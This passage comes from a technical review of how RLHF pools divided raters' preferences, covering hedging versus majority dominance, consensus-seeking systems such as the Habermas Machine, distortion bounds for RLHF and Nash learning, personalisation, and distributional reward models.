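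The political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral. Evidently, these models could already give more neutral answers when instructed to, without training on new ratings.

The survey results fit majority dominance better than compromise, but they don't measure hedging. A poll question makes the model pick an option, while a chatbot user usually gets several paragraphs, so a model might always choose one side in a poll and always list both sides in conversation. A narrower range of answers is also consistent with either majority dominance or compromise, because a model that gives everyone the same balanced answer has narrowed its range as much as one that always takes the majority's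 side.

### What developers ask for in writing

Developers now write documents describing how they want their models to behave, and these influence ratings as well as models. The defaults in OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in 2024, included "Express uncertainty", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". According to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the company intended it as guidance for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF. Raters who follow such guidance will prefer some hedged answers for the same reason that InstructGPT's raters may have, so hedging that comes from ratings can also be what the developer asked for.

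OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 version, lists five values: fidelity to what people intend, avoiding harm, honesty and openness, support for people's own choices, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. For factual claims, this means hedging in proportion to the model's actual uncertainty, which rules out both InstructGPT's needless hedging and the overconfidence that Zhou and colleagues found. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed style guidance.

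The new Spec also covers ambiguous requests. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the rule as saying that the model should cover all the plausible meanings if it can and ask for clarification as needed. The AI judge in the previous section also scored answers that covered several meanings higher than requests for clarification. A model trained under this rule could produce answers that look like compromises between raters who read the question differently, even though the developer wanted the model to combine several meanings.

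Anthropic separates the two kinds of hedging fairly explicitly in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks for well-calibrated confidence and discourages deliberate vagueness and needless caveats. On contested political questions, it wants Claude to give balanced information and, by default, not to volunteer opinions. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to state the answer plainly, even if some people won't like it.

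Written rules don't guarantee that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models tended to do better on presenting varied political opinions than on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, but the scores show why a rule may not explain a model's answers, even on a topic the rule covers.

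### Rival causes

Several of these causes can produce the same answer to a single question. A chatbot might have learned to list both sides of the main-street debate from raters who disagreed, from raters who all followed a neutrality rule, or from one AI judge. The causes differ more in where else hedging should appear and what should eliminate it.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Closest evidence so far |
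|---|---|---|
| Pooling raters who disagree | Hedging on questions that divide raters, if they value a middle answer fairly highly; no such hedging in a model trained on any one group | Theory and simulations with numbers, but no direct test on generated text |
| Instructions to reward humility | Hedging even on easy questions and when raters agree; less of it if the instructions change | Ouyang and colleagues' explanation of InstructGPT's hedging |
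| A shared dislike of doubtful wording | Fewer factual hedges after training, even on answers that are wrong | Zhou and colleagues on wording and Leng and colleagues on confidence ratings |
| An AI judge's preference for hedges | More hedging even with a single judge; less of it if another method labels the same answers | Liang and colleagues' image models |
| Written rules about neutrality | Balanced answers on political topics however raters divide; one-sided answers when users ask for them | OpenAI's test for political bias |
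| Majority dominance | One view when the model has to choose; more hedging when it argues for the other side | Santurkar and colleagues' survey results and Amayuelas and colleagues' uneven hedging |
| Habits of the base policy | Similar hedging before and after training on ratings | Zhou and colleagues' base models, which expressed doubt more often than certainty |

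## Whether raters accept compromise answers and what they lose by them

The usual complaint about compromise answers is that they please nobody. Pairwise comparisons can't show whether this is true, as noted in the first section, so a few researchers have asked people directly which answers they accept. Others have worked out how much satisfaction a divided group of raters can lose when everybody gets the same policy.

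### Accepting more than one answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge chatbot answers to 107 questions about matters such as religion, language and work. The questions were based on topics that recurred in Malaysian online discussions. Each question had three answers, and three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept all three answers or none.

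The participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. On 85 of the 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two of the three answers. On 23 questions, at least two answers were accepted unanimously. Chua and colleagues conclude that a training method that keeps only the most popular answer discards others that most people would accept.

The 79% mostly shows that these participants were fairly easy to satisfy, since they accepted most of the answers they saw. If every judgment had been random, with an independent 65% chance of "acceptable", about 80% of the questions would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure is therefore little evidence about whether participants agreed on which answers were good, but it does count against the idea that people reject everything except their own favourite.

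The study by Chua and colleagues can't show whether people like compromises more or less than one-sided answers. They planned for each question to have one answer that agreed, one that disagreed and one that balanced the two, but the models that wrote the answers didn't reliably follow this plan. On sensitive questions, the models sometimes hedged even when they were supposed to take a side. Some participants did accept balanced answers. On a question about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, two of three accepted an answer that weighed moral principle against career obligations, while all three accepted one that gave pragmatic advice.

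### Statements written to win agreement

Experiments at Google DeepMind give better evidence, because the participants stated their own opinions before they judged a compromise. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues recruited 3,211 people in the UK and put them in groups, mostly of four or five. Each group received a question, such as whether to renationalise the railways, and each member wrote a short opinion. The system then worked in four steps.

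1. A language model with 70 billion parameters read the opinions and drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on.
2. A reward model read one member's opinion and one draft, and predicted how far that member would agree with it. It repeated this for every member and every draft.
3. The system averaged the predictions for each draft and picked the draft with the highest average.
4. The members rated the chosen statement on a seven-point scale of agreement.

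The researchers had trained the reward model on earlier participants' ratings and fine-tuned the writing model on statements those participants considered well written.

In about half the rounds, the members started on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of these divided rounds, every member agreed at least somewhat with the same statement from the system. In the divided rounds, 65.6% of the system's statements divided the group less than the original question had. People with opposing views can therefore agree with the same statement fairly often, although in most divided rounds no statement had everyone's agreement.

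The resulting statements weren't always halfway between the opinions. When three people were asked whether to lower speed limits, two wanted to leave most limits alone, and the third wanted lower ones to reduce pollution and deaths. The model wrote, in line with the majority, that current limits were appropriate. It also drew on some of the third person's reasons in recommending stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

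Bakker and colleagues also had participants rate the other members' opinions alongside the model's statements. Participants rated their favourite of three statements above their favourite of those opinions 65% of the time. But they didn't compare the statements with their own opinions, so the result could also have come from a group in which every member likes their own view best and the joint statement second. Pooled comparisons favour a compromise in that kind of group.

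A model could also score well by writing pleasant prose that almost anyone would agree with. To test for this, the researchers left some members' opinions out of the model's input without telling those members. The excluded members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than the others did on the seven-point scale, but thought it about as well written. Agreement therefore depended partly on whose opinions the model was given.

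Surprisingly, the rule for combining predictions made no reliable difference to the ratings, whether the draft chosen was the one with the highest average predicted agreement or the one that the least satisfied member was predicted to like most. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed the approach into the Habermas Machine. Its reward model predicts how each group member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule that limits the effect of near-duplicate drafts picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement in writing, and the system drafts new versions that take the criticisms into account.

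Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who had received some training and could earn a bonus, so this doesn't show that the machine would beat professional mediators. Participants also preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases, depending on the cohort. In another experiment, groups ranked revisions higher when the system had been given their criticisms than when it hadn't, so the criticisms themselves helped.

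Groups were less divided after using the machine, whereas people who only read one another's opinions didn't converge. Support for the majority's position grew, so at least some of this convergence was towards the majority and not the middle. However, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the machine's initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, and that its revised statements gave the minority more than its proportional share.

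### Designed compromises and accidental ones

These experiments show that people often accept a compromise written for them. The Habermas Machine uses each member's opinion, predicts each member's reaction and lets the members object. A reward model trained on pooled ratings does none of this, and can rank a hedge first even if no rater would agree with it.

When Bakker and colleagues left some members' opinions out of a joint statement, those members found it well written but agreed with it less. Most people who use a chatbot are in much the same position, because they took no part in rating its answers.

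The two kinds of compromise also serve different purposes. A town council that must publish one position on the main street needs a text all its members can sign, but a resident who asks a chatbot about the street doesn't need to agree with anyone. People might approve of a statement as a joint position and still find it a poor answer to their own question. Tessler and colleagues partly dealt with this by asking participants whether they personally agreed with each statement, but they didn't test the statements as replies to individual users.

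*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe to compromises designed for approval, which is that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. On Volpe's reading, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for good discussion and never argued that discussion should aim at it. The paper concludes from such criticism that approval isn't enough and that people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their views. Ordinary RLHF gives raters no way to do either.

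Other systems don't seek a single statement, or make agreeing on one less work. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants in the Habermas Machine must keep reading, writing and coming back. It contrasts that machine with Pol.is, a platform that maps disagreement by grouping people according to how they vote on one another's comments. It also cites work by Fish and colleagues on choosing a set of statements that represents a population's opinions proportionally. A chatbot could similarly give several frank answers and say who holds each, which would show the user the disagreement without blending the positions.

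### How much satisfaction a shared policy can lose

Raters may accept an answer and still be much worse off than they could have been. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss. They suppose that each rater values each answer at some utility between 0 and 1, and define

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility under the trained policy

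A distortion of 1 means that raters do as well on average under the trained policy as under the best achievable one. A distortion of 3 means that they get a third as much on average. Both policies must obey the same limit on drift from the base policy. The paper's bounds are for the worst possible population of raters, so they don't measure the usual loss.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes an answer to the same prompt, and its score is the share of raters who prefer its answer. The goal of training is an equilibrium policy, one that no rival can beat more than half the time.

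The equilibrium can be a mixture of answers. Suppose raters split into three equal groups, which rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from best to worst. Two thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A policy that always gives the same answer would lose to one that gives the answer most raters prefer to it. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. For a single prompt with no penalty for drift, choosing the equilibrium is the voting rule that social choice theorists call maximal lotteries.

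The bounds depend on s, the steepness of choice from the theory section. Gölz and colleagues call it β, but this report already uses β for the strength of training. The table gives the worst-case distortion when s is large and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

| Method | No limit on drift from the base policy | Limited drift |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per rater | at least about s/2 | at least about s/2 |
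| Nash learning | about s/2 | about s/2 |
| RLHF | at least about s, at most of order s² | can grow exponentially with s |

The exact figure for Nash learning is (s/2) × (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), which is about 2.1 when s is 4 and 5 when s is 10. No method that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a lower figure, however many raters there are.

A population with s = 10 shows why. About 5% of raters value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 95% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. The 5% almost always choose a, the 95% choose against it slightly more than half the time, and every pair of answers splits 50–50. The average utility of a is about 0.048, five times that of any other answer, but the votes don't distinguish it from the others. A method that picks at random will probably give people one of the bland answers.

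RLHF's exponential losses come from a different problem. In Gölz and colleagues' example, most of the comparisons involve an answer c that the base policy almost never writes. With s = 10, suppose that nearly everybody values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, while one rater in 5,000 values b at 1 and the other two at 0. Because of that minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the policy can't move far enough from the base policy to write c often, RLHF pushes it towards b, whose average utility is about 1/500 of a's.

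The exponential bound is poor evidence that RLHF makes models bland, because in this example RLHF selects an answer that almost nobody wants over the one that most people mildly like.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a reply presented at ICML in 2026, suggests that such extreme losses can be avoided. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the losses to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and those that the base policy writes. When the two distributions match and training clips extreme rewards, the worst-case distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to s, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. In a typical range of penalties for drift, a mismatch multiplies the loss by roughly the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two distributions. They conclude that RLHF does not usually break down simply because users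 have diverse preferences.

Developers should be close to the favourable case if they sample the compared answers from the model they are about to train, but may be further from it if they reuse comparisons of other models' answers. Even in the favourable case, the guarantee allows a large loss when s is large, and it does not show whether the policy that causes the loss is a compromise.

### Why Nash learning can still choose the hedge

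Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, but it doesn't avoid compromises. As Halpern and colleagues note, if one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery gives that answer all the probability. A policy that sometimes gave any other answer would lose to one that always gave the winner. In the three-group case from the theory section, the hedge beats each group's favourite 2 to 1, so the equilibrium policy always gives the hedge.

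Nash learning without a penalty for drifting from the base model would always give a compromise answer that had a 51% majority over each rival. With a lead that small, an RLHF policy would still give a mixture of answers unless β was very high, so Nash learning can hedge more consistently than RLHF. In practice, though, Nash learning usually includes a drift penalty, which keeps the policy closer to the base model's mixture.

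The hedge can also win when every group values it little. Suppose each of the three groups values its own favourite at 1, the other favourites at 0 and the hedge at 0.1. With s = 20, the hedge beats each favourite by about 59 to 41, so Nash learning always gives the hedge. The average utility is then 0.1, compared with 0.33 for always giving any one favourite. The distortion is 3.3, well within the guarantee of 10. With s = 4, raters choose less consistently, so the hedge loses to each favourite by about 59 to 41 and Nash learning gives the favourites instead.

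Nash learning does remove compromises that rank first only because of which other answers are in the pool. In the theory section's example with options a, b and c, it picks the polarising a over the bland b because a beats both alternatives. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change Nash learning's result. Comparing the two methods on the same judgments could therefore show whether a hedge has majority support against each rival or ranks where it does because of the other answers in the pool.

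### The best target for one policy

Both methods try to infer from votes what is good for the population. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that if raters belong to types with different rewards, the only suitable target for a single policy is a weighted sum of the types' rewards. If each person has equal weight, this sum is the average reward.

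The proof relies on the fact that a rater's choices reveal only the differences between their rewards for the answers. Adding the same amount to all of one rater's rewards therefore shouldn't change how a sensible target ranks the answers. Summing the raters' rewards meets this condition, but many other ways of combining them don't.

Developers can't learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons, for the reasons given in the theory section. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to any smooth link between rewards and choices. They also show that developers who know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person can estimate how much raters vary and partly correct for it. If every type of rater judges every pair of responses, developers can learn the best policy exactly, but methods that skip the reward model can then use only the pairs on which all types agree. To use the rest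 of the data, developers must learn a separate reward for each type.

Standard training can favour a middling answer, which Shirali and colleagues call "mediocrity promotion". In their example, three groups of equal size judge summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
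| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda score, and they are also the third group's favourite. The example assumes steepness 1, at which medium beats each of the other lengths by only 50.3% to 49.7%. If the base policy wrote all three lengths equally often, training at β = 10 would raise the share of medium summaries from 33% to 36%. Training on the average reward instead would cut it to 2%. The pooled policy loses about 9% of the achievable average reward, mostly because it has learned almost no preference.

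Their second example uses a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from the answers of Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Modestly changing how often each option appeared in comparisons produced a different Borda winner. The conditions for a middling winner can therefore occur in real opinion data, but the respondents were describing their own plans and were not asked to rate "not too likely" as an answer for everyone.

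### When fairness favours the middle

Maximising the average isn't the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, so maximising the average doesn't favour either answer. Many people would choose the first because no rater gets an answer worth only 1.

Nash welfare (unrelated to Nash learning) captures this by multiplying utilities instead of adding them. For one rater from each half, the first answer scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second 3 × 1 = 3. A rule based only on the worst-off rater's utility also favors the first, by 2 to 1. On these views, a compromise can be the right choice even if it leaves average satisfaction unchanged or slightly lower.

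But these rules need information that choices alone don't provide. Suppose we add 10 to both of the second rater's utilities, changing them from 2 and 1 to 12 and 11. The rater's choices stay the same. The products are now 2 × 12 = 24 for the hedge and 3 × 11 = 33 for the polarising answer, so Nash welfare favours the polarising answer. The rule that protects the worst-off favours it too. Anyone who defends a hedge as fair therefore needs to know how well off the two sides are to begin with, as well as which answers they prefer. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater can reveal enough to apply fairness rules, but only under certain assumptions about the raters' preferences.

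A model can also be fair by varying its answers. Suppose one polarising answer is worth 3 to the first rater and 1 to the second, and another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. If the model gives each answer half the time, the value averages 2 for each rater, the same as the compromise. This might satisfy somebody who asks about many small matters, but it is less attractive to somebody who asks one important question and gets the answer worth 1.

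### Different answers for different people

Supporters of personalisation reject the assumption that everybody should get the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the simplest argument. In their example, there are two answers and two equally common types of user, and each type values a different answer at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that gives each type its favourite has an average of 1. If there were also a compromise answer worth 0.8 to everybody, it would be the best shared answer but would still give users less than personalisation does.

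Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to test their method, which lets the policy depend on a user's groups. With Nash learning, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, so that group got about 78% of what the best single policy for its members would have given. Their method reduced the distortion to 1.08, which raised the worst-served group's share to about 93%. The improvement depends on the groups being predictive of what people like. If they aren't, the worst-case guarantee is no better than for a shared policy.

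The gain was worthwhile but modest, and choosing a coffee is an easy case for personalisation because one person's choice does not harm anyone else.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooled training serves an "average user" who may not exist. Personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark. Gârbacea also argues that adapting to users with minority preferences needn't make the model worse for anyone else.

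However, the paper's complaint about mediocrity covers two different failures, compromise answers and majority dominance. In one of its examples, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, and Gârbacea expects the trained model to follow the majority and be direct. Personalisation would still help the other 40%, so the case for it doesn't depend on pooling ratings producing compromise answers.

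Gârbacea accepts that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values in place and make them easier to manipulate. Halpern and colleagues add that a personalised model may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Gârbacea proposes adapting to individuals only within safety limits that apply to everyone. Shirali and colleagues also think one shared policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and it is the only option when the model can't tell which type of user it is serving.

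In the main street example, a fully personalised model would argue for closure when talking to supporters and against it when talking to opponents. Both groups would be satisfied, so a measure based on their ratings would give the model a perfect score. The score would not reflect the loss to public debate if neither side ever heard the other's reasons. OpenAI's test for political bias, described in the previous section, treats amplifying a user's political stance as a fault.

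Much of the disagreement in real preference data is easier to deal with. Zhang and colleagues found that raters most often differed over length, and a model can learn how long a user likes answers to be with little risk of skewing their view of the world. On political questions, users can do some of the personalising themselves. Someone who gets a balanced answer about the main street can ask for the best case for closing it. Users may therefore lose less from a balanced first answer than the distortion figures suggest, because those figures are based on each person getting only one answer.

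## Reward models that predict a spread of opinions

A pooled reward model's score doesn't distinguish an answer that everybody finds mildly acceptable from one that divides people sharply. Suppose half the raters give answer A, the frank case for closing the main street, 5 points and the other half give it 1. Everybody gives answer C, the list of considerations, 3 points. Both answers average 3. If raters always pick the answer they value more, half pick A and half pick C, so a pooled reward model trained on this comparison alone scores the two equally.

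A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, which should be wide for A and narrow for C. Developers can then see which answer is divisive. Whether their language model becomes blander depends on what they do with that information.

### Two ways to represent the spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two forms of the model. The mean-and-variance form describes the scores for an answer a by a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). When a rater prefers a to b, the loss is

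loss = −log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The fraction measures the gap between the means against the combined spread. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model predicts that 92% of votes go to a. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 68%.

The categorical form doesn't assume a bell curve. It uses n evenly spaced scores (ten in the experiments) and predicts pᵢ(a), the probability that answer a gets the i-th score. The loss is

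loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ(a) pⱼ(b) w(i, j)

where w is 1 if i is greater than j, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the chance that a score drawn for a beats a score drawn for b. This form can give A one peak at 5 and another at 1. A bell curve with the same mean and variance has its peak at 3, a score that nobody gave A.

Both forms learn only from votes, so they have to infer the spread from how often an answer beats different opponents. If we add one answer that every rater values at 2 and another that every rater values at 4, C always beats the first and always loses to the second. A gets half the votes against each, because half the raters put it above both and half put it below both. The models therefore predict a wide spread for an answer whose win rate hardly changes with the quality of its opponent.

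This inference can fail. When two equal and opposite camps split every pair evenly, as in the first section, a model that gives both answers the same mean score fits the votes perfectly, whatever spreads it predicts. With only one vote from each rater, firm views also look the same as wavering ones. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method that minimises an average loss, as most practical methods do, can reliably estimate from anonymous comparisons how much raters' preferences vary. Two judgments from each rater solve the problem, because raters with firm views repeat their votes and raters who waver often don't.

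### Disagreement is not lack of data

The spread in these models, unlike the margin of error in a poll, does not shrink as more people respond. A's scores remain 5 and 1 however many raters the developers hire. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their models estimate the variation that would remain with unlimited data.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a method for choosing among several candidate answers without retraining the language model, treat the two kinds of spread separately. With n ratings for each of K candidates, their penalty for not knowing an answer's true average is proportional to

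σ × √(log(K/δ) / n)

where δ is the chance of error that the developer accepts. Going from 4 ratings to 400 makes this penalty ten times smaller. Their penalty for disagreement doesn't shrink in this way.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model whose predicted distribution of scores can have several peaks. The paper presents a wide spread both as a sign of low confidence and as a way to capture disagreement among raters. The difference matters when developers decide whether to avoid answers with a wide spread. An answer scored with low confidence may turn out to be bad for everybody, but if the model correctly predicts that half the raters love an answer, avoiding it denies those raters something they love.

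### Measuring hidden influences on a dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the predicted spreads to measure how much a whole dataset depends on things the reward model can't see, such as who the rater was. They define

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within answers)

The r² value is the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explain, and 1 − r² is the share due to hidden influences. A few very divisive answers can lower r² a lot. In the earlier simulation with numbers from 0 to 1, raters disagree about only a fifth of the options, yet the true r² is 0.34.

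Their main test used Anthropic's public data, in which some labels record the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A model could have guessed the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness labels mostly came with requests designed to provoke harmful answers. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
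|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both forms of the model detected the mixture without being given any information about it. The absolute values are less informative, since one form attributes 11% of the variation in the helpfulness labels to hidden influences and the other 37%. The categorical loss also depends only on the order of the ten scores, so spacing them unevenly would change r² without changing any predicted vote. A developer can compare datasets using one form of the model, but shouldn't read 1 − r² as the amount of disagreement. The conflict here was between two sets of instructions, which may be easier to detect than a conflict between opinions.

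### Finding the pairs that divide raters

Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can identify individual pairs of answers that real people disagree about. Their variance model also predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, but it learns from ties and from the strength of each preference. A difference in scores below 0.5 is treated as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training matches the predicted share of each label to the share of raters who gave it. During training, the model also treats the two answers' scores as correlated, because one person tends to rate similar answers alike. The correlation is stronger when more raters call the pair a tie.

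A pair of answers looks contested if the gap between their mean scores is small compared with the spreads. For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the probability of each score from 1 to 5. They measure how divisive an answer is by multiplying its predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5. For answer A, that product is 0.25, the highest possible.

They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. As the detector's threshold varies, the curve plots the share of contested pairs it catches against the share of other pairs it wrongly flags. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random contested pair as more contested than a random uncontested one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy in the table is how often the model correctly predicts which answer a rater preferred.

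| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean-and-variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean-and-variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-score classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, which is 0.115 better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues report a larger improvement, 0.16, which is roughly the gap between the new model and the Bradley-Terry model, whose score of 0.458 was worse than guessing. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly contested. If the new model's scores for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 20% of the pairs in its top-scoring tenth would be strongly contested. Flagging that tenth could help a developer decide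 which pairs to send to more raters, but most of the flagged pairs would be false alarms.

The variance model still represents each answer's ratings as a distribution with a single peak. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found that 28% of answers had helpfulness ratings in separate clusters, and 24% had both low and high ratings. They built a reward model that uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to turn random noise into a score in small steps. Running it 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can have any shape.

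The diffusion model predicted several peaks for 63.2% of answers that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of answers whose ratings were within a point of each other. It therefore predicts a split more often when people disagree, but it still often does so when they hardly differ. By these figures, about 53% of the answers with several predicted peaks had ratings two or more points apart, compared with 43% of all answers.

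### Why votes do not set a scale

In May 2026, Fang and colleagues gave a formal account of a further weakness in the mean-and-variance model, which earlier researchers had noted. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, the predicted votes stay the same:

(2μ(a) − 2μ(b)) / √(4σ(a)² + 4σ(b)²) = (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)

The same is true for any positive constant, so votes alone can't show whether a standard deviation of 2 is large or small. The constant also cancels in r², but it can change which answer a developer selects. Suppose the developer scores each answer by subtracting half the variance from the mean. An answer with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 scores 2.5, which is higher than the 2.2 scored by an answer that everybody values at 2.2. After doubling, the first answer scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the second scores 4.4, so the developer selects the second.

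Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra labels for each answer, called anchors. One records whether the answer clears a low bar, τ₁, and the other whether it clears a high bar, τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of clearing them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard bell curve with Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂, and solving the two equations gives

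σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)  and  μ = τ₁ + σz₁

If the bars are at 2 and 4, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = −1. Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 1. If the probabilities are 69% and 31% instead, the mean is still 3 but the standard deviation is 2.

The solution relies on the bell curve. A, with its scores of 5 and 1, clears both bars exactly half the time, so z₁ and z₂ are both zero and the formula divides by zero. Two camps with nobody in between are thus the hardest case for it. (The cut-offs of 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' model also set a scale, since doubling every score would turn some predicted ties into preferences.)

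In simulations, where the anchors came from the same distribution of opinions as the votes, the method recovered both the means and the spreads. Existing datasets have no anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues had either a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge score each answer in the real data. They set the bars at the 25th and 75th percentiles of those scores. They then trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons. The model with anchors was right 78% to 82% of the time, depending on the source of the anchors. The same model without anchors scored 73%, and Bradley-Terry models scored 72% with vote shares and 76% with majority labels. On a benchmark of human preferences, however, one version with DeepSeek anchors scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares, which scored 59.3%.

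These gains may come from learning from a better scorer rather than from separating the mean from the spread, since the Skywork model that supplied some of the anchors itself scored 93% on RewardBench. Each anchor also came from one automated scorer, so it carries no direct information about whether people disagree.

### How caution can favour bland answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that developers use the spread cautiously, by ranking answers by a low quantile, such as the score that only 1% of the predicted scores fall below, instead of by their average score. They tested this on 187 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful answer to the same request. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of pairs. The categorical model, using the 1% quantile, ranked it higher in 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was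 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

Caution itself made a larger difference than it appears from those figures, because the categorical model favoured the harmful answer in 32% of pairs when its average scores were used. The helpfulness labels reward such an answer and the harmlessness labels penalise it, so its predicted scores spread widely and its score at a low quantile is poor.

A frank answer to a contested question can have the same profile. A's scores of 5 and 1 have a variance of 4, while C's scores have a variance of 0. The averages are equal, so any rule that penalises spread picks C. The penalty is often big enough to pick something much worse than C. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one such rule by asking how low the expected score could fall if an adversary could shift the predicted distribution at a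 cost. With β as the strength of training, as in the earlier sections, the cautious score is

−(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × score))

For a bell curve, this equals the mean minus β/2 times the variance. It approaches the plain average as β goes to zero, and the lowest score in the distribution as β grows. If the developer uses the same β to set the strength of training and the degree of caution, stronger training brings more caution.

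An answer that everybody values equally has no spread, so its score under each of these rules is that value. The table shows how high that value must be for the answer to beat A.

| Rule | Value needed to beat A |
|---|---|
| Average score | above 3.0 |
| Mean minus 0.4 standard deviations | above 2.2 |
| Hahami and colleagues' rule at β = 1 | above 1.7 |
| The same, treating A's scores as a bell curve | above 1.0 |
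| 1% quantile of A's actual scores | above 1.0 |
| 1% quantile of a bell curve with A's mean and variance | above −1.7 |

Under the last rule, an answer that everybody rates 0 beats A, even though nobody rates A below 1. Hahami and colleagues warn that the bell-curve version of their rule can also give a value below every score in the sample.

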